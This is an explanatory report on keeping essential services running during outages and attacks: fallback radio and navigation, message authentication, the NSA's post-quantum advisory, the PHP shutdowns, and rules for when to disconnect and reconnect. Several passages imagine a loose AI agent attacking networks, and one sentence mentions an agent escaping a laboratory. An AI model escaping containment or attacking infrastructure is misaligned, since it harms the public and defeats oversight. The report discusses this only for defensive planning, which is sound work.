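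Officials and L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network for the FAA, agree on most of what happened. L3Harris had been replacing old copper lines with fibre and installed a new router at a radio site in Arkansas. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment. L3Harris blocked traffic from that site and a radar site in Texas, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

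L3Harris and federal officials disagree about who was at fault for the nationwide ground stop. On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the switch to fibre had made worse, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change (Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The next day, the head of the FAA blamed a "bad installation" (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in the Senate that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly, that the equipment itself was not defective, and that monitoring of the network had also been inadequate. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that 68 earlier installations had gone without incident and that L3Harris had not yet handed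 over its logs.

The 68 successes suggest that something was different about this site, but the difference could be a wrong setting or a combination of equipment that the other sites did not have. L3Harris has an obvious interest in blaming the routers, and Duffy, who is asking Congress for another $50 billion, has one in blaming the contractor. The logs should resolve much of the dispute. The FAA has found no evidence of a cyberattack, and neither account involves satellites or AI. On the day, the company that makes SMART denied any connection.

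A regional centre can normally hand aircraft to its neighbours. When a contractor set fire to the Chicago centre in 2014, the surrounding centres took over its airspace for more than two weeks while the FAA rebuilt the centre. In November 2026, most of the neighbours had the same problem because they all depended on one network, which made this a common-cause failure. The ground stop still worked as a safety fallback, since it protected everyone in the air. But it provided almost none of the service passengers had paid for, and a stop of several weeks would need a plan for which flights to run first.

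An attacker could also exploit the backup radios. Ordinary aviation radio has no way to check who is speaking, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can give a pilot false instructions. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published on 5 November by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the FAA needs to do more to protect its communications against such attacks.

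### What countries have to agree on

A country can buy atomic clocks and inertial sensors on its own, but it needs to coordinate radio backups with other countries. Ships and aircraft cross borders, and their operators will install a receiver only if it works at both ends of the journey.

| Fallback | Signals | Receivers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| eLoran | Neighbours need compatible transmitters and a common time | Few ships carry one, so approval standards and perhaps a duty to fit them would help | Little |
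| R-Mode | Coastal states need the same tones and published beacon positions | Still largely experimental | Little |
| VOR, distance measuring and ILS | Already standard worldwide | Already on airliners | Regular practice without GPS |
| Inertial sensors and clocks | None | None beyond ordinary safety approval | Recognising when a false signal has corrupted them |
| Landmarks and stars | None | None | International rules already require it for ships' officers |
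| Separating aircraft by time | Neighbouring centres need agreed crossing points and intervals | None | Joint drills |

Aviation is in the best position because the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, standardised its beacons long ago. The main risk is that governments close too many of them to save money. At sea, shipowners have little reason to buy eLoran or R-Mode receivers until there are signals, and governments have little reason to fund signals that no ship can use. Insurers and ship classification societies, which set technical standards for ships, could help to break the deadlock. One of these societies, Japan's ClassNK, revised its guidelines on 20 October to cover ships with systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew. This rewards shipowners for installing detection systems, but those systems do not give the crew another way to find the ship's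 position.

Governments could agree to give neighbouring countries several years' notice before closing a transmitter those neighbours rely on, and the chance to pay to keep it open. Such an agreement could have helped Britain in 2015. A ban on jamming civilian signals would be simpler but looks less realistic. Gaur notes that the rules of the International Telecommunication Union largely exclude military use of the radio spectrum, and militaries cause much of the interference.

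## Communicating when the internet or its encryption fails

Many offices run their telephones, email and video calls over one internet connection, so they have no second channel if it fails. If intruders may be on that connection, staff need an out-of-band channel, which shares no network or login with the system under suspicion. In 2023 the FBI and CISA warned that a criminal group called Scattered Spider often joined the calls in which its victims were discussing how to get rid of it.

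### What one call depends on

Suppose a water company's duty manager uses an app on her laptop to warn a hospital that its water pressure will soon fall.

| Dependency | What it does for the call | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Runs the laptop, the router and the equipment in the street | The laptop has a battery, but the router stops at once |
| Internet routing | Finds a path between the two networks | The call cannot get through, even if every cable is intact |
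| Cloud login | Checks the manager's password | She cannot open the app or her contacts |
| Timing | Keeps mobile masts in step | Masts interfere with each other, and wrong clocks make valid certificates look expired |
| Encryption keys | Scramble the call and identify the server | The app refuses to connect, or connects to an impostor |

One fault can disable several means of communication at once. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command cut the links between Facebook's data centres, and its servers then withdrew the routes that connected them to the rest of the internet. Facebook was offline for about six hours, and its engineers lost the internal tools they needed to repair it. In July 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its network for about a day. Its engineers relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send them competitors' SIM cards. Any organisation could keep a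 few SIM cards from other carriers in case its own fails.

### The end of the old telephone network

An old corded telephone needed neither a login nor mains power at home. The exchange powered it by sending about 50 volts down the copper line, and had its own batteries and generators. BT plans to close Britain's analogue network on 31 January 2027. It had planned to do this in December 2025, but in 2024 it postponed the closure, partly to allow more time for people with telecare alarms, which call for help at the press of a button. Some of these alarms had failed after engineers converted the line to digital.

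Some copper wires will carry broadband for years after that date, but a broadband phone needs a router with mains power, so these lines will no longer serve as a fallback. Ofcom, the British regulator, requires providers to offer customers who depend on a landline a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. An hour is enough for most cuts, but after Storm Arwen in November 2021, nearly 40,000 customers had no electricity for more than three days.

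Keeping the old network is unrealistic because its equipment is failing and spare parts are scarce. Companies should check before January which lift alarms, burglar alarms and remote pumping stations still use that network to send alerts.

### What people used when Outlook failed

Microsoft's Outlook outage in November 2026 left millions of people without email. The Straits Times reports that it affected major banks and shipping firms, and that some organisations fell back on telephones, faxes and Bluetooth.

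This was a fairly easy test, because telephones still worked and staff had no particular reason to doubt who was calling. Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres, so it can pass a file across an office but not to a ship. Modern offices often run their phone and fax over their internet connection, so a wider outage would have cut those off too. Even in this outage, a firm that kept its telephone numbers only in Outlook would have struggled. The report shows that people improvised but not how well, since it gives no figures for how much business the substitutes carried.

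### Eight fallbacks

The values below are typical ones, and terrain, weather and equipment can change them a great deal.

| Fallback | Range | Capacity | Power | Checking who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave networks such as SHARES | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | One conversation, or slow text | Car battery or generator | Hard without codes, since anyone can transmit |
| Amateur radio | From a town to another continent | One conversation, or slow text | Car battery or generator | Hard, since call signs are easy to imitate |
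| Satellite phone | Nearly worldwide, outdoors | One call, or 2.4 kilobits a second on older handsets | Its own battery | Fairly easy, by calling back |
| Emergency-service radio | A region, or a few kilometres between handsets | Many short calls | Handset batteries, and backup power at masts | Easy, since the network recognises each handset |
| Priority calling | Wherever the phone network works | Ordinary calls | Same as the phone network | Fairly easy, by calling back |
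| Short-range mesh | Tens of metres to a few kilometres per hop | Short texts | Small batteries | Depends on the app |
| Broadcast radio | A region or a country | One programme for any number of listeners, with no replies | Batteries for listeners, a generator for the station | Fairly easy, from a known station |
| Courier | Anywhere with a passable road | Terabytes, hours late | Fuel, or none for a cyclist | Easy if the recipient knows the courier |

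SHARES is an American programme, run by CISA, that links about 3,000 shortwave stations belonging to government agencies and infrastructure companies. Shortwave signals travel far because they bounce off the upper atmosphere, but operators have to change frequency between day and night, and a solar storm can block the signals for hours. Amateurs use similar equipment and often volunteer in disasters, but American rules forbid them from encrypting messages to hide their meaning, so a hospital could not use amateur radio to send patients' names privately.

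Satellite phones can work when local networks are damaged, but they depend on a company's ground stations and software. In February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe by sending them destructive commands.

America's priority calling service, GETS, puts officials' calls ahead of others when the phone network is crowded, but it doesn't work if the network is down. Britain's emergency services have their own radio network, Airwave, which the government plans to replace with a service on a commercial 4G network. The new service will give them better data links, but a failure of the commercial network could cut them off at the same time as the public's mobile phones.

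In a mesh network, each phone or small radio relays messages from nearby devices. A mesh works well in a dense crowd or on a hospital site, but badly across empty countryside. Researchers found in 2020 that Bridgefy, a popular mesh app, let attackers read messages and impersonate users. Broadcast radio is one of the best ways to tell the public what to do. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many people followed the news on battery radios after their phones lost service.

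Couriers are slow to arrive but can carry large amounts of data. A driver who takes a one-terabyte disk to a site three hours away moves data at an average of 740 megabits a second, about 300,000 times the rate of the older satellite handset. Large backups should therefore go by road and urgent instructions by radio.

### Rationing a slow channel

A 2-kilobyte message holds about 300 words. At 2.4 kilobits a second it takes

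2,000 × 8 / 2,400 ≈ 6.7 seconds

so the channel can carry 540 such messages an hour. In practice, the radios also need time to make contact and confirm that each message arrived. The table assumes 5 seconds for this.

| Transmission | Time | Messages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One 2-kilobyte message, without overheads | 6.7 seconds | 540 |
| One 2-kilobyte message | 11.7 seconds | 309 |
| One 200-byte form | 5.7 seconds | 635 |
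| Ten 200-byte forms sent together | 11.7 seconds | 3,086 |
| One 3-megabyte photograph | 2 hours 47 minutes | Fewer than 1 |

Making messages ten times shorter only doubles the number that get through, because each transmission still has the same overhead. Sending ten short forms in one transmission raises the number to ten times the original. An organisation should therefore design short standard forms in advance and send routine ones in batches.

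It also needs someone to decide which messages go first. If staff submit 400 full messages an hour, the queue grows by 91 an hour, so after eight hours 728 messages are waiting and a new one takes almost two and a half hours to reach the front. If an operator sends warnings of danger to life first, each one waits only about 12 seconds for the current transmission to finish. A three-minute voice call takes as long as 15 full messages, so most traffic should be text.

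### Knowing who is speaking

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, but it doesn't stop someone who has taken over an account from sending them in its owner's name. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts* (2026) reproduces a 20 March notice in which CISA and the FBI warned that Russian intelligence services were phishing for the messaging accounts of officials, military personnel and journalists.

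The simplest way to check a caller's identity is still to call back on a listed number, which works against both faked caller numbers and cloned voices. It fails if an intruder has diverted the listed number, and it needs a working telephone at both ends.

Radio operators can identify each other with codes exchanged in advance. The water company and the hospital each keep the same numbered list. The hospital asks for code 17, the company reads it out and asks for code 18 in return, and both cross them off. With four-digit codes, an impostor who guesses once has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. However, the codes only identify the caller at that moment, so an attacker with a transmitter could wait until the two sides had exchanged codes and then broadcast a false order to close a valve.

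A shared secret key protects the order itself, as test keys did for telexed payment orders. The sender's computer calculates a short authentication code from the key and the whole message, and the recipient's computer checks it. Each message should also carry a number, or an attacker could record a genuine order and replay it the next day. The computers don't need a network connection for this.

This method suits slow radio because its authentication codes are short. At 2.4 kilobits a second, a 16-byte code takes a twentieth of a second to send. A signature from the largest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature scheme, is 4,627 bytes long and takes 15 seconds. The drawback is having to hand out the keys. Fifty organisations that want a separate key for every pair need 1,225 keys. If all fifty share one key, a thief who steals one copy can impersonate any of them.

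Two-person confirmation guards against a mistake or a coerced employee. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. Afterwards it required two people to approve each alert. The second person adds little if both are listening to the same convincing fake call, so that person should verify it through another channel.

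### What the agencies and companies disclosed

Shared keys and code lists require a meeting or a courier beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need, which is why the internet relies on it. It lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and it lets anyone check a digital signature without being able to forge one. The two main kinds are RSA, which is based on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, based on a different mathematical problem. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST has standardised ML-KEM to replace them for agreeing keys and ML-DSA to replace them for signatures.

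On 2 December 2026, the NSA told the operators of America's classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the agency said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

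The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum algorithms and speed up the move "as soon as possible". The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* notes that some versions also listed SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, said he had missed the request to include it.

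The two official assessments sound contradictory, but both could be true if an attack costs a government millions of dollars per key. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. It describes this as an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

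The NSA has told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods it does not approve for those systems, including some that protect websites and sign software. It does not say that anyone has broken them, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*. As a stopgap, it suggests larger versions of old algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. An executive order from June had already required agencies to protect the most important systems by 2030 for key agreement and by 2031 for signatures, and to finish the rest by 2035. Large organisations in Britain should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

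Many readers confused the undisclosed discoveries with research that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that one of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm that beats earlier ones only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, and is dramatically slower at the sizes in use. Anthropic said this result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

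Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that a group of outside cryptographers agreed there was no practical break. She thinks commentators should have waited for that assessment, and that there is plenty of time for the migration. Her argument is sound for the lattice papers but weaker for whatever prompted the NSA to urge an upgrade. A US official described that as a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

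### What is still rumour

The best-argued guess comes from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He thinks RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be safe to use for a while.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the elliptic curve P-256 was broken, but cryptographers may call a system broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warnings.

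These accounts are probably not independent, since Valsorda worked from the NSA's text and Schneier's source may have talked to others. If Valsorda is right, an operator can use P-384 or a larger RSA key as a stopgap, but if Prince's advice reflects what he knows, neither is safe.

An unreviewed paper may be related. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that researchers in Bochum, Germany, published an algorithm in late October that attacks elliptic curves with an ordinary computer. For a curve of b bits, the number of steps grows roughly as

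2^(C·b / (log b)^¼)

where C is an unknown constant. With logarithms to base 2 and b = 256, this gives 2 to the power of about 152·C. The best earlier methods need about 2^128 steps, so at this size the new algorithm is faster only if C is below about 0.84. The researchers give no cost for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key. The paper also builds on another AI-assisted result that mathematicians are still checking.

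By 4 December nobody had published the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. NIST had issued a short statement on 3 December. According to Soghoian, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier retirement date for the old ones, but named no algorithms. He understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. This keeps an attack from spreading, but it also means a hospital can't tell which of its systems to fix first.

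### What this means for backups

A company can still restore a backup after someone breaks the backup's encryption. But an outsider can then read the backup or replace it with a forgery.

Backup software often encrypts the data with a secret key and then encrypts that key with a public one. A thief who has copied the backup needs to break only the public-key encryption to read it, and the company cannot re-encrypt the stolen copy. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a hospital takes 5 years to change its encryption and its records must stay secret for 20, the last records sent under the old encryption need protection until 25 years from now. Some secrets will leak if anyone can break the old encryption before then.

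Forgery matters more during recovery. Staff who rebuild a bank's computer systems from scratch check the supplier's digital signature on each piece of software, so an attacker who could forge that signature could supply a malicious copy. The bank can reduce this risk by calculating a fingerprint of each clean copy when storing it and keeping the printed fingerprints in a safe. Public discussion of the new discoveries has centred on public-key methods, which these fingerprints do not use.

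Equipment is harder to protect. The NSA notes that signature checks built into hardware are difficult to update, and that devices without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement later. A water company that buys spare controllers now should ask which signatures they accept, or the spares may be obsolete before it needs them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency advises isolating and monitoring systems that operators cannot fix immediately.

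The opposite risk is a hurried upgrade that breaks working systems. Many security experts expect the move to post-quantum encryption to take most organisations several years (Alspach, 2026, *Tech Giants Back Push To 'Accelerate' Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*). Soghoian fears a rush like the Y2K effort without its years of testing. NIST recommends "crypto agility", the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting operations. Hybrid encryption also helps, because an attacker has to break both an old method and a new one. Mozilla says Firefox already uses post-quantum encryption for 52 per cent of its connections. No publicly trusted authority yet issues post-quantum certificates, so a browser can protect the contents of a connection better than it can prove who is at the other end.

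Remote logins to backup servers and links that carry long-lived secrets should take priority over emergency radios that rely on shared keys delivered by hand.

### Hotlines between states

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct link the next year. It carried text rather than speech, which gave translators time and left a record. Operators sent test messages every hour, and a radio circuit through Tangier backed up the main cable.

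The hotline encrypted each message with a one-time key, a random sequence as long as the message. Both sides used the key once and then destroyed it. Each country delivered its key tapes through its embassy. If the key is random and stays secret, no quantum computer or advance in mathematics can recover the message. Every message uses up some of the key, but storage is now cheap, and a courier could carry enough key for 500,000 messages of 2 kilobytes on a one-gigabyte card. The two sides would still need authentication codes, because an attacker who guesses the text of a message can alter it without knowing the key.

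The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article by Kelly and colleagues, proposes a wider system called CATALINK, a resilient global communications network that could help leaders prevent a conflict or stop one from escalating. Nuclear-armed states would use it to exchange short, authenticated messages without relying on the internet. Every participant could inspect the equipment's design, because no government would trust a rival's equipment without being able to inspect it. The planned US–China incident line could use the same methods.

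Governments can refuse to talk even when the line between them works, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. CATALINK would help most when both governments want to talk but their usual networks are down or may be compromised. An uncontrolled AI agent on those networks could create that situation. Routine test messages would show beforehand whether the link worked and whether anyone was on duty to reply.

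## Deciding when to disconnect and when to reconnect

A government can learn through a hotline that an AI agent is loose, but someone still has to decide whether to disconnect the services it might reach. Waiting for proof gives the agent more time to act, but disconnecting at every alert would soon do more harm than the attacks.

### The switching threshold

Suppose a water company's detection tools flag a possible intruder. Let q be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss that switching to the fallback would avert if it is, and C the cost of switching, which the company pays either way. Switching averts a loss of qL on average, so it is worthwhile when qL > C, or

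q > C / L

With C at $2 million and L at $100 million, the threshold is 2 per cent. The company would break even at that level, because switching for 50 alerts that each had a 2 per cent chance of being real would cost $100 million and on average stop one attack that would have cost the same. Many managers would still want to be surer before switching.

The table applies the rule to the example detectors from the section on recognising AI agents.

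| Evidence | Chance that the threat is real | Average loss averted | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | 0.9% | $0.9 million | No |
| Two alerts, when the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.8% | $1.8 million | No, but it is close |
| Two alerts, when it repeats a tenth of them | 8% | $8 million | Yes |
| Two independent alerts | 90% | $90 million | Yes |

The rule compares switching now with never switching, but the company can often wait an hour for better evidence. If the alarm is false, waiting saves C. If it is real, the intruder does further damage D in the meantime. Waiting is therefore better when

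(1 − q)·C > q·D

At a q of 5 per cent, waiting saves $1.9 million on average. If the intruder could do $10 million of damage in that hour, waiting costs only $0.5 million, so the manager should wait. If an AI agent could do $50 million of damage in the same hour, waiting costs $2.5 million, so she should switch at once. If $90 million of the damage is already done by the time she decides, switching can avert only the remaining $10 million, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

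Irreversible harm lowers the threshold because it makes L larger. The US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at roughly $13 million. If the attack would also kill ten people, L rises to $230 million and the threshold falls to just under 0.9 per cent, so even the single alert narrowly exceeds it. But disconnecting can also kill people, for instance by stopping ambulance dispatch, and those deaths should be counted in C.

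When L is uncertain, the manager should use its average rather than its most likely value. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of costing $20 million and a 10 per cent chance of costing $820 million, the average is $100 million and the threshold is still 2 per cent. A manager who used $20 million would set the threshold at 10 per cent and ignore alerts she should act on. Two independent alerts would make an attack likely enough to justify disconnecting at either threshold.

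### Who may order isolation

A night-shift manager can't use the rule if she first has to find out who is allowed to apply it. Wasil and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers for their emergency plans in advance and specify which agency is responsible for what. An operator can do the same on one sheet of paper. The division of responsibilities below is only a suggestion.

| Step | Who may order it | May software do it alone? |
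|---|---|---|
| Block one account | Any analyst on duty | Yes |
| Stop remote access to the controls | The shift supervisor | Yes, after testing |
| Isolate the vital systems | The duty manager, or the supervisor if the manager does not answer within 15 minutes | No |
| Cut off a service that others use | The chief executive or a named deputy | No |

Software can safely take the steps with a low C, because even a weak alert is enough to justify them. Automatically isolating a whole plant is more dangerous. An attacker who learns what triggers the isolation can stop the service by faking an alert. And if thousands of operators use the same tool, one faulty update could isolate them all at once, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers.

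Governments have limited powers to order organizations to disconnect systems. CISA can give binding orders to federal civilian agencies but can only advise most private companies. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct operators of essential services to act against threats to national security, for example by isolating high-risk systems.

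Fear of blame also discourages managers from disconnecting, because people notice an unnecessary shutdown but not a delay that happened to cause no harm. In EenVandaag's *Lek in programmeertaal PHP*, the Dutch security expert Inge Bryan argues that society should reward organisations that go offline as a precaution.

### The PHP shutdown

Bryan was speaking on 21 October 2026, when thousands of organisations had to make this decision within hours. PHP, a programming language that helps run about 70 per cent of the world's websites, had two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. According to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026), the security firm Calif found the flaws in August with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found them independently some weeks later, also with AI's help. PHP's developers were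 preparing a fix in secret when details leaked on 20 October.

The shutdowns began the next day, although some press reports date them to 22 October. Helsinki Times' *Government websites shut down in Finland over critical security flaws* reports that Finland's state IT centre, Valtori, began blocking public traffic to government websites at 12.45 p.m., about four hours before the fix was due. Valtori knew of no attack, and the government's internal network kept running. The Czech government closed its website three hours after the fix came out, to install it. The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) also lists others that took websites or online services down, including French prefectures, the Port of Rotterdam, many Dutch hospitals, Japan's tax agency and the bank Mitsubishi UFJ. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the website that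 carries its guidance, which supports its advice to keep isolation plans on paper.

Most operators decided for themselves whether to disconnect. The Dutch government asked website owners to assess their own risk and consider going offline, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). Amsterdam's Schiphol airport withdrew its app but kept its website.

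Many sites were back within hours. The website of DigiD, the Dutch government's login service, was closed for most of the day, but Welingelichte Kringen's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* notes that the login screen other sites rely on kept working. The Dutch data protection authority's site was still down on 22 October. Life.ru's *Цифровой блэкаут в Финляндии*, a Russian report citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, says full restoration in Finland could take weeks. There seems to be no public estimate of the shutdowns' total cost.

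The evidence is mixed on whether the disconnections were worth it. Cloudflare's chief executive said that his company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the public announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions (quoted in The Journal's *Websites around the world go dark after critical security flaws exposed*). But according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed some weeks later, mainly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. A working attack needed details of the target's memory that are hard to learn from outside without crashing the program.

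The internet-mapping company Censys identified 2.6 million computers running PHP. Even if attackers broke into 100 of them, the average chance of a break-in was 1 in 26,000, so disconnecting paid off only where the loss from a break-in (L) was more than 26,000 times the cost of disconnecting (C). A website that loses $1,000 by closing for a day would need more than $26 million at stake to justify closing. This calculation leaves out break-ins that the shutdowns prevented and those not yet discovered. However, *AI-discovered security flaws trigger website shutdowns worldwide*, in the Helsinki Times, reports that 1.5 million of those computers ran versions that had no fix at first. Many of them probably stayed online, and there is still no sign of mass break-ins, so most of the websites that closed would probably have been fine if they had stayed open.

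Nobody could know that on 21 October, and the warnings were less independent than they looked. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that two security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. CISA listed the flaws as actively exploited, but it also uses that term for failed attempts and would not say which it had seen. A manager who counted these as three separate confirmations would have greatly overestimated q. The number of attempts was also a poor guide to q, which depends on whether an attempt would succeed against her server before she could install the fix.

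Operators who could expect a fix in four hours lost little by closing their sites, and doing so was reasonable given what people knew. The case for closing was weaker for hospitals. The Dutch security expert Bert Hubert told EenVandaag that a customer can buy shoes another day, but losing a hospital's appointment site is serious.

Hospitals could make the decision easier by lowering C in advance. DigiD did this by closing its information pages and keeping its login screen. In *How I Took PHP Offline Without Taking My Sites Down*, Croker (2026) describes keeping all his websites online by removing PHP from them until the danger passed. A site that only displays information can run without PHP by serving saved copies of its pages.

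### When others use the service

A single shutdown can stop many services. When the Danish municipal IT company Kombit shut down several of its systems, schools across the country lost the platform they use to communicate with parents, according to The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble*. A Dutch shutdown kept more than a hundred public bodies from publishing official notices until the next day.

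The same can happen across borders. Suppose one country runs a login service that hospitals in a neighbouring country also use. Disconnecting it would cost the first country $2 million and the neighbour $5 million, and would avert a loss of $100 million, all in the first country. If the first country counted only its own costs, it would disconnect once q passed 2 per cent. If it counted both countries' costs, the threshold would be 7 per cent. At a q of 4 per cent, the first country gains from disconnecting, but the two countries together lose. If an intruder could also reach the neighbour's hospitals through the service, L rises and the threshold falls again. The two governments can work out these figures beforehand and agree on what the neighbour gets in return, such as an hour's notice or a local copy of the login records.

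The warning itself should go to the neighbour's national contact, who calls back on a listed number to check it. It can be short enough for a slow radio link:

- which service is going offline, and when
- whether attacks have succeeded or only been attempted
- what to search for
- when the next message will come

The second item would have prevented much of the confusion over PHP. The contact then passes the warning to the hospitals, which need time to bring out their own paper forms.

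### Britain's plans

On 12 October 2026, nine days before the PHP shutdowns, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans for handling incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the ministry responsible for digital policy are to develop ways to contain them. The government also plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and so that these can be properly reviewed.

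In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, says the announcement makes almost no firm commitments, with no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The reporting duty is only under consideration, and it might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services.

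Her last point is the most serious. Near misses are some of the best evidence for estimating q, but many happen inside a developer's own tests, where no victim will see them. An operator can report that someone tried to log in to its pumps, but it can't report that an agent found a way out of a laboratory and stopped. The government's later promise of another £120 million for the AI Security Institute should improve testing, but it doesn't oblige developers to report near misses.

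### Evidence that the system is clean

Installing a fix does not remove an intruder who has already used the flaw to get in. When CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the PHP flaws by 29 October, it also told them to examine affected systems for signs of a break-in, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*.

Evidence about whether a suspect system is clean has to come from outside it. Eurasia Review notes that software running entirely in an environment the attacker controls cannot certify that environment as clean. Staff can compare installed programs with fingerprints kept offline, read the logs of neighbouring systems, or watch the network for unexplained connections.

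The switching rule also helps to decide when to stop checking. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an intruder is still inside, an intruder who remains would cause $100 million in losses, each check takes a day and finds 90 per cent of intruders, and each day of isolation costs $0.5 million. The first check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $18 million. If it finds nothing, the chance that an intruder remains falls to 2.4 per cent, and a second check is worth $2.2 million. If that also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.25 per cent. The company should then reconnect, because a third check would be worth only $0.22 million, less than the $0.5 million cost of another day of isolation. This calculation assumes that an intruder missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by the next. Two people reading the same log would tend to miss the same intruders, so they count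 as little more than one check.

Staff should issue new credentials only after cleaning the system, because an intruder who is still inside can read the new passwords. PHP attackers could have copied passwords, access keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in, without fully taking over the server. Staff therefore need to change the passwords, replace the keys and end every open session, all from a machine that was never connected to the suspect system.

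### Reconnecting in stages

The water company can then reconnect in the reverse order. It first reconnects its vital systems to one another, then lets data flow out to the office, then accepts data from the office, and restores remote access last. Staff monitor each stage for a day or two before starting the next, and keep the isolation points ready in case they have to cut the link again.

Commands queued while the plant was disconnected can do harm when it reconnects. For example, a scheduling program in the office may have queued a sensible order on Monday to run a pump at full speed, but running it on Thursday could burst a pipe under repair. Eurasia Review recommends reconnecting in stages so that such commands do not run unnoticed. The company can hold the queue in a separate store, delete expired orders, and have a person release the rest one by one.

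The hospital pharmacy from the section on continuity planning has to combine two sets of records. In an eight-hour outage, its pharmacists approve 384 orders by hand and 576 wait. If the wards' computers had already stored 40 of the 384 and send them again when the link returns, 40 patients could get a medicine twice. A number printed on each paper form and typed into the computer lets staff match the two. They can then sort the orders:

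| Order | What staff do |
|---|---|
| On paper and in the queue | Record it as filled and delete the queued copy |
| On paper only | Enter it, and have a second person check the entry |
| In the queue only | Ask the ward whether the patient still needs it |
| The paper and the queue disagree | Hold it until the prescriber confirms the dose |
| Nobody recognises it | Hold it, and keep it as possible evidence of tampering |

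If staff make a mistake in 2 per cent of entries, typing in 384 orders produces about eight errors, so the second check is worth the time. Banks can reconcile payments in much the same way, but a bank needs the other bank's agreement before reversing a payment.

### A joint exercise

A joint exercise could test whether a warning from one organisation leads to a sensible decision at another, which separate drills would not show. It could involve an AI developer, a water company, a hospital, a bank and the national contacts of two countries. Before it starts, each operator should write down the five things Eurasia Review recommends settling for every essential service: the minimum output, what the service depends on, which independent evidence remains, the limits on reduced operation, and the conditions for returning to normal.

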